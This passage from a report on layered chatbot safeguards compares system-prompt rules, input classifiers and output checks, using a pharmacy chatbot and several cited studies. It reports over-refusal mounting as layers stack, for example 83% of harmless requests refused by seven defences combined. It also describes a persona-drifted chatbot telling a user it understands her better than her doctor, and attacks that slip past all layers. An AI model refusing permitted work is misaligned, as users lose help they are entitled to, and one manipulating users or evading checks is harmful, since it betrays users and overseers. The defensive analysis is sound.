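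The operator also has to decide how to handle requests that are out of scope but harmless. Pal and colleagues let each team at Uber choose between blocking such requests and letting the agent answer or redirect the user. A preset refusal is a poor way to redirect users. If a customer asks the pharmacy chatbot where to get a passport photo, a written rule lets it say that it only handles pharmacy questions and that the shop has a photo booth.

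A persona can shift without any forbidden request. Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy chatbot that she cannot sleep, that her family is tired of hearing about it, and that only the chatbot listens. A classifier for dosing questions should let these messages through, although they are the kind that caused drift in Lu and colleagues' simulations. The chatbot might eventually tell her that it understands her better than her doctor does. She would still not have asked for anything the classifier could have refused, and a stricter threshold would only turn her away sooner.

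A check on the reply has a better chance of catching a persona shift. Ahmed and colleagues' output check compares each reply with a sample reply in the intended persona and sends the reply for review if the two differ in meaning by more than a set limit. But seven of the 32 attacks that got past all three of their layers changed the persona too little to reach that limit.

In the last row, the pre-call classifier fails because it runs before the reply exists. A customer might ask a question the pharmacy wants answered, such as what the leaflet for her new tablets says about alcohol, and the chatbot might look up the wrong leaflet and tell her that drinking is safe. The classifier also fails when an innocent question leads the chatbot to retrieve a document in which an attacker has planted an instruction. In both cases, it could prevent the harmful reply only by blocking the innocent question.

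Checks on the reply also make mistakes. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, Jev reviewed 79 replies without seeing the questions and blocked 13, six of which were safe.

### What two layers let through

Suppose the pharmacy's written rule fails on 20% of requests for a dose and its classifier misses 5%. Of 1,000 such requests, the classifier misses 50. If the two defences fail independently, the rule also fails on 20% of those 50, so 10 customers get a dose, or 1% of the total. If the rule fails on every request that the classifier misses, all 50 customers get a dose, the same 5% as with the classifier alone.

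*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the formula for cases in between. With failure rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between the failures, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the pharmacy, a correlation of 0.2 between the two layers' failures gives a joint failure rate of 2.7%. The joint rate reaches its maximum of 5% at a correlation of only 0.46, because the layers fail at different rates and their failures can't match perfectly. A moderate correlation can therefore remove the whole benefit of the second layer.

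Failures may coincide because some requests are hard for any defence. Both the classifier and the chatbot could fail on a dosing question in unusual wording. In that study, the difficulty of the harmful task accounted for 71% of the average correlation between pairs of defences, based on six of the defences and excluding the guard model.

Wrongful refusals accumulate as layers are added. If the written rule refuses 4% of harmless questions and the classifier 2%, the pair refuses between 4% and 6%. That range assumes the layers don't affect each other, but they can. All seven defences together refused 83% of the matched harmless requests, although only 60% had been refused by at least one defence tested alone. When the researchers left out the guard and attacked the other six defences as a whole, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with the 47% implied by the separate tests.

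Some of those defences alter the input or the reply that others then judge. A pre-call classifier and a written rule should interfere with each other less, since the classifier decides before the chatbot reads anything, but the pharmacy would still need to test them together. Fixed test sets make both written rules and classifiers look more effective than they are, because people who want a forbidden answer change their approach when one attempt fails.

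### Enforcement outside the model or judgement inside it

Security specialists tend to favour enforcing rules outside the model. OWASP, for example, advises keeping critical rules out of the system prompt. Torkian and Zhou (2026), in *Carolina Guide*, apply the same principle to a university chatbot that answers questions about academic policy. They argue that an institution with strict limits on what it may tell students needs to enforce them through the system's architecture, because a model's training and prompt cannot guarantee that the chatbot will follow them. Separate enforcement also lets an operator log each decision, retrain the guard without touching the chatbot, and keep the same guard when it changes models.

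The opposing view is that good refusals depend on context, which the chatbot has and a classifier often lacks. A nurse and a frightened parent may ask about a dose in the same words, and the chatbot can ask who is writing and why. Many classifiers also use fixed categories of harm that do not match an operator's rules. *LPG* (2026) gives the examples of a personnel department's chatbot that has to avoid discrimination in hiring and a financial adviser's chatbot that has to include legal disclaimers. Newer classifiers accept written rules, but reordering the rules changed the accuracy of one, DynaGuard, by up to 7.4 percentage points.

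*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) describes a mathematical limit on guards. If a language model can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some precisely stated policies, no such algorithm exists, so a perfect guard for them cannot be built. The paper concludes that guardrails should support responsible human judgement instead of replacing it, and that withholding permitted information can also do harm, for instance by preventing someone from recognising a danger.

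The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't establish how often a real guard makes mistakes. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer the chatbot's judgement, because a language model is an algorithm too and its refusals face the same limit. A chatbot that caps the length of its replies has a finite number of possible outputs, so an enormous list could in principle sort them into allowed and forbidden. The pharmacy's practical difficulty is instead that its staff might disagree about whether "follow the leaflet, which says two tablets" is dosing advice.

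Whether a rule is in the system prompt or given to a separate classifier, a model has to interpret it correctly. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading language models and 5 guards that accept written policies, and found all of them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or a policy introduced new concepts. Checking the rules one at a time helped. A short, self-contained rule is therefore better suited to a classifier than a policy full of exceptions.

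### How operators combine them

Most guidance for operators recommends using both. According to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the major AI developers have converged on layered safeguards. The paper cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, which discusses protections for user inputs, tool use and final outputs.

Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends that operators screen each user's input with a small model such as Claude Haiku 4.5, write a system prompt that states the limits and explains how to refuse, and monitor outputs for signs of successful attacks. It also suggests slowing down or banning users who keep trying to get around the rules. It gives no figures for how much any of these steps helps.

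In one of its examples, a layered design for a financial adviser's chatbot, the system prompt tells the chatbot to call the screening tool before it handles a query. This weakens the separation that makes a pre-call classifier useful, because the screening depends on a soft rule, and a chatbot that drops its instructions could skip the check. An operator can avoid this by having ordinary code run the screen before every call to the chatbot.

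Carolina Guide, which Torkian and Zhou built for the University of South Carolina, runs its first check outside the chatbot. A component called the orchestrator classifies each question and refuses prohibited ones, such as requests for course recommendations, before the system searches any documents. If the question passes, a language model drafts an answer under written constraints. Another component then checks the draft, corrects minor violations and replaces the draft with a refusal if it finds a serious one. Every substantive answer must cite at least one official document.

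Torkian and Zhou tested these protections with 30 questions but excluded one from the results because the system had found no documents for it. The system refused 12 of the 14 questions it should have refused and answered 14 of the 15 harmless ones. With only 14 cases, the 86% refusal rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 96%. Each test was a single question, and none was a prompt injection. The results also do not show which layer made each refusal, so an operator cannot use them to determine how much the written constraints add to the system's checks.

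One of the two misses was a question about the university's Aiken campus, for which the system retrieved rules from the Columbia campus. A student could ask that in good faith, and nothing in the wording would trigger an input check. The draft check was supposed to catch such mismatches but did not.

When the system rejects a question as out of scope, it also searches the official documents for related material and offers the student reworded questions that it can answer. This takes about 150 milliseconds. Torkian and Zhou have not yet measured whether students use the suggestions. The idea would suit the pharmacy, where a customer whose question about a dose triggers the classifier could receive a link to the right leaflet and the pharmacist's number.
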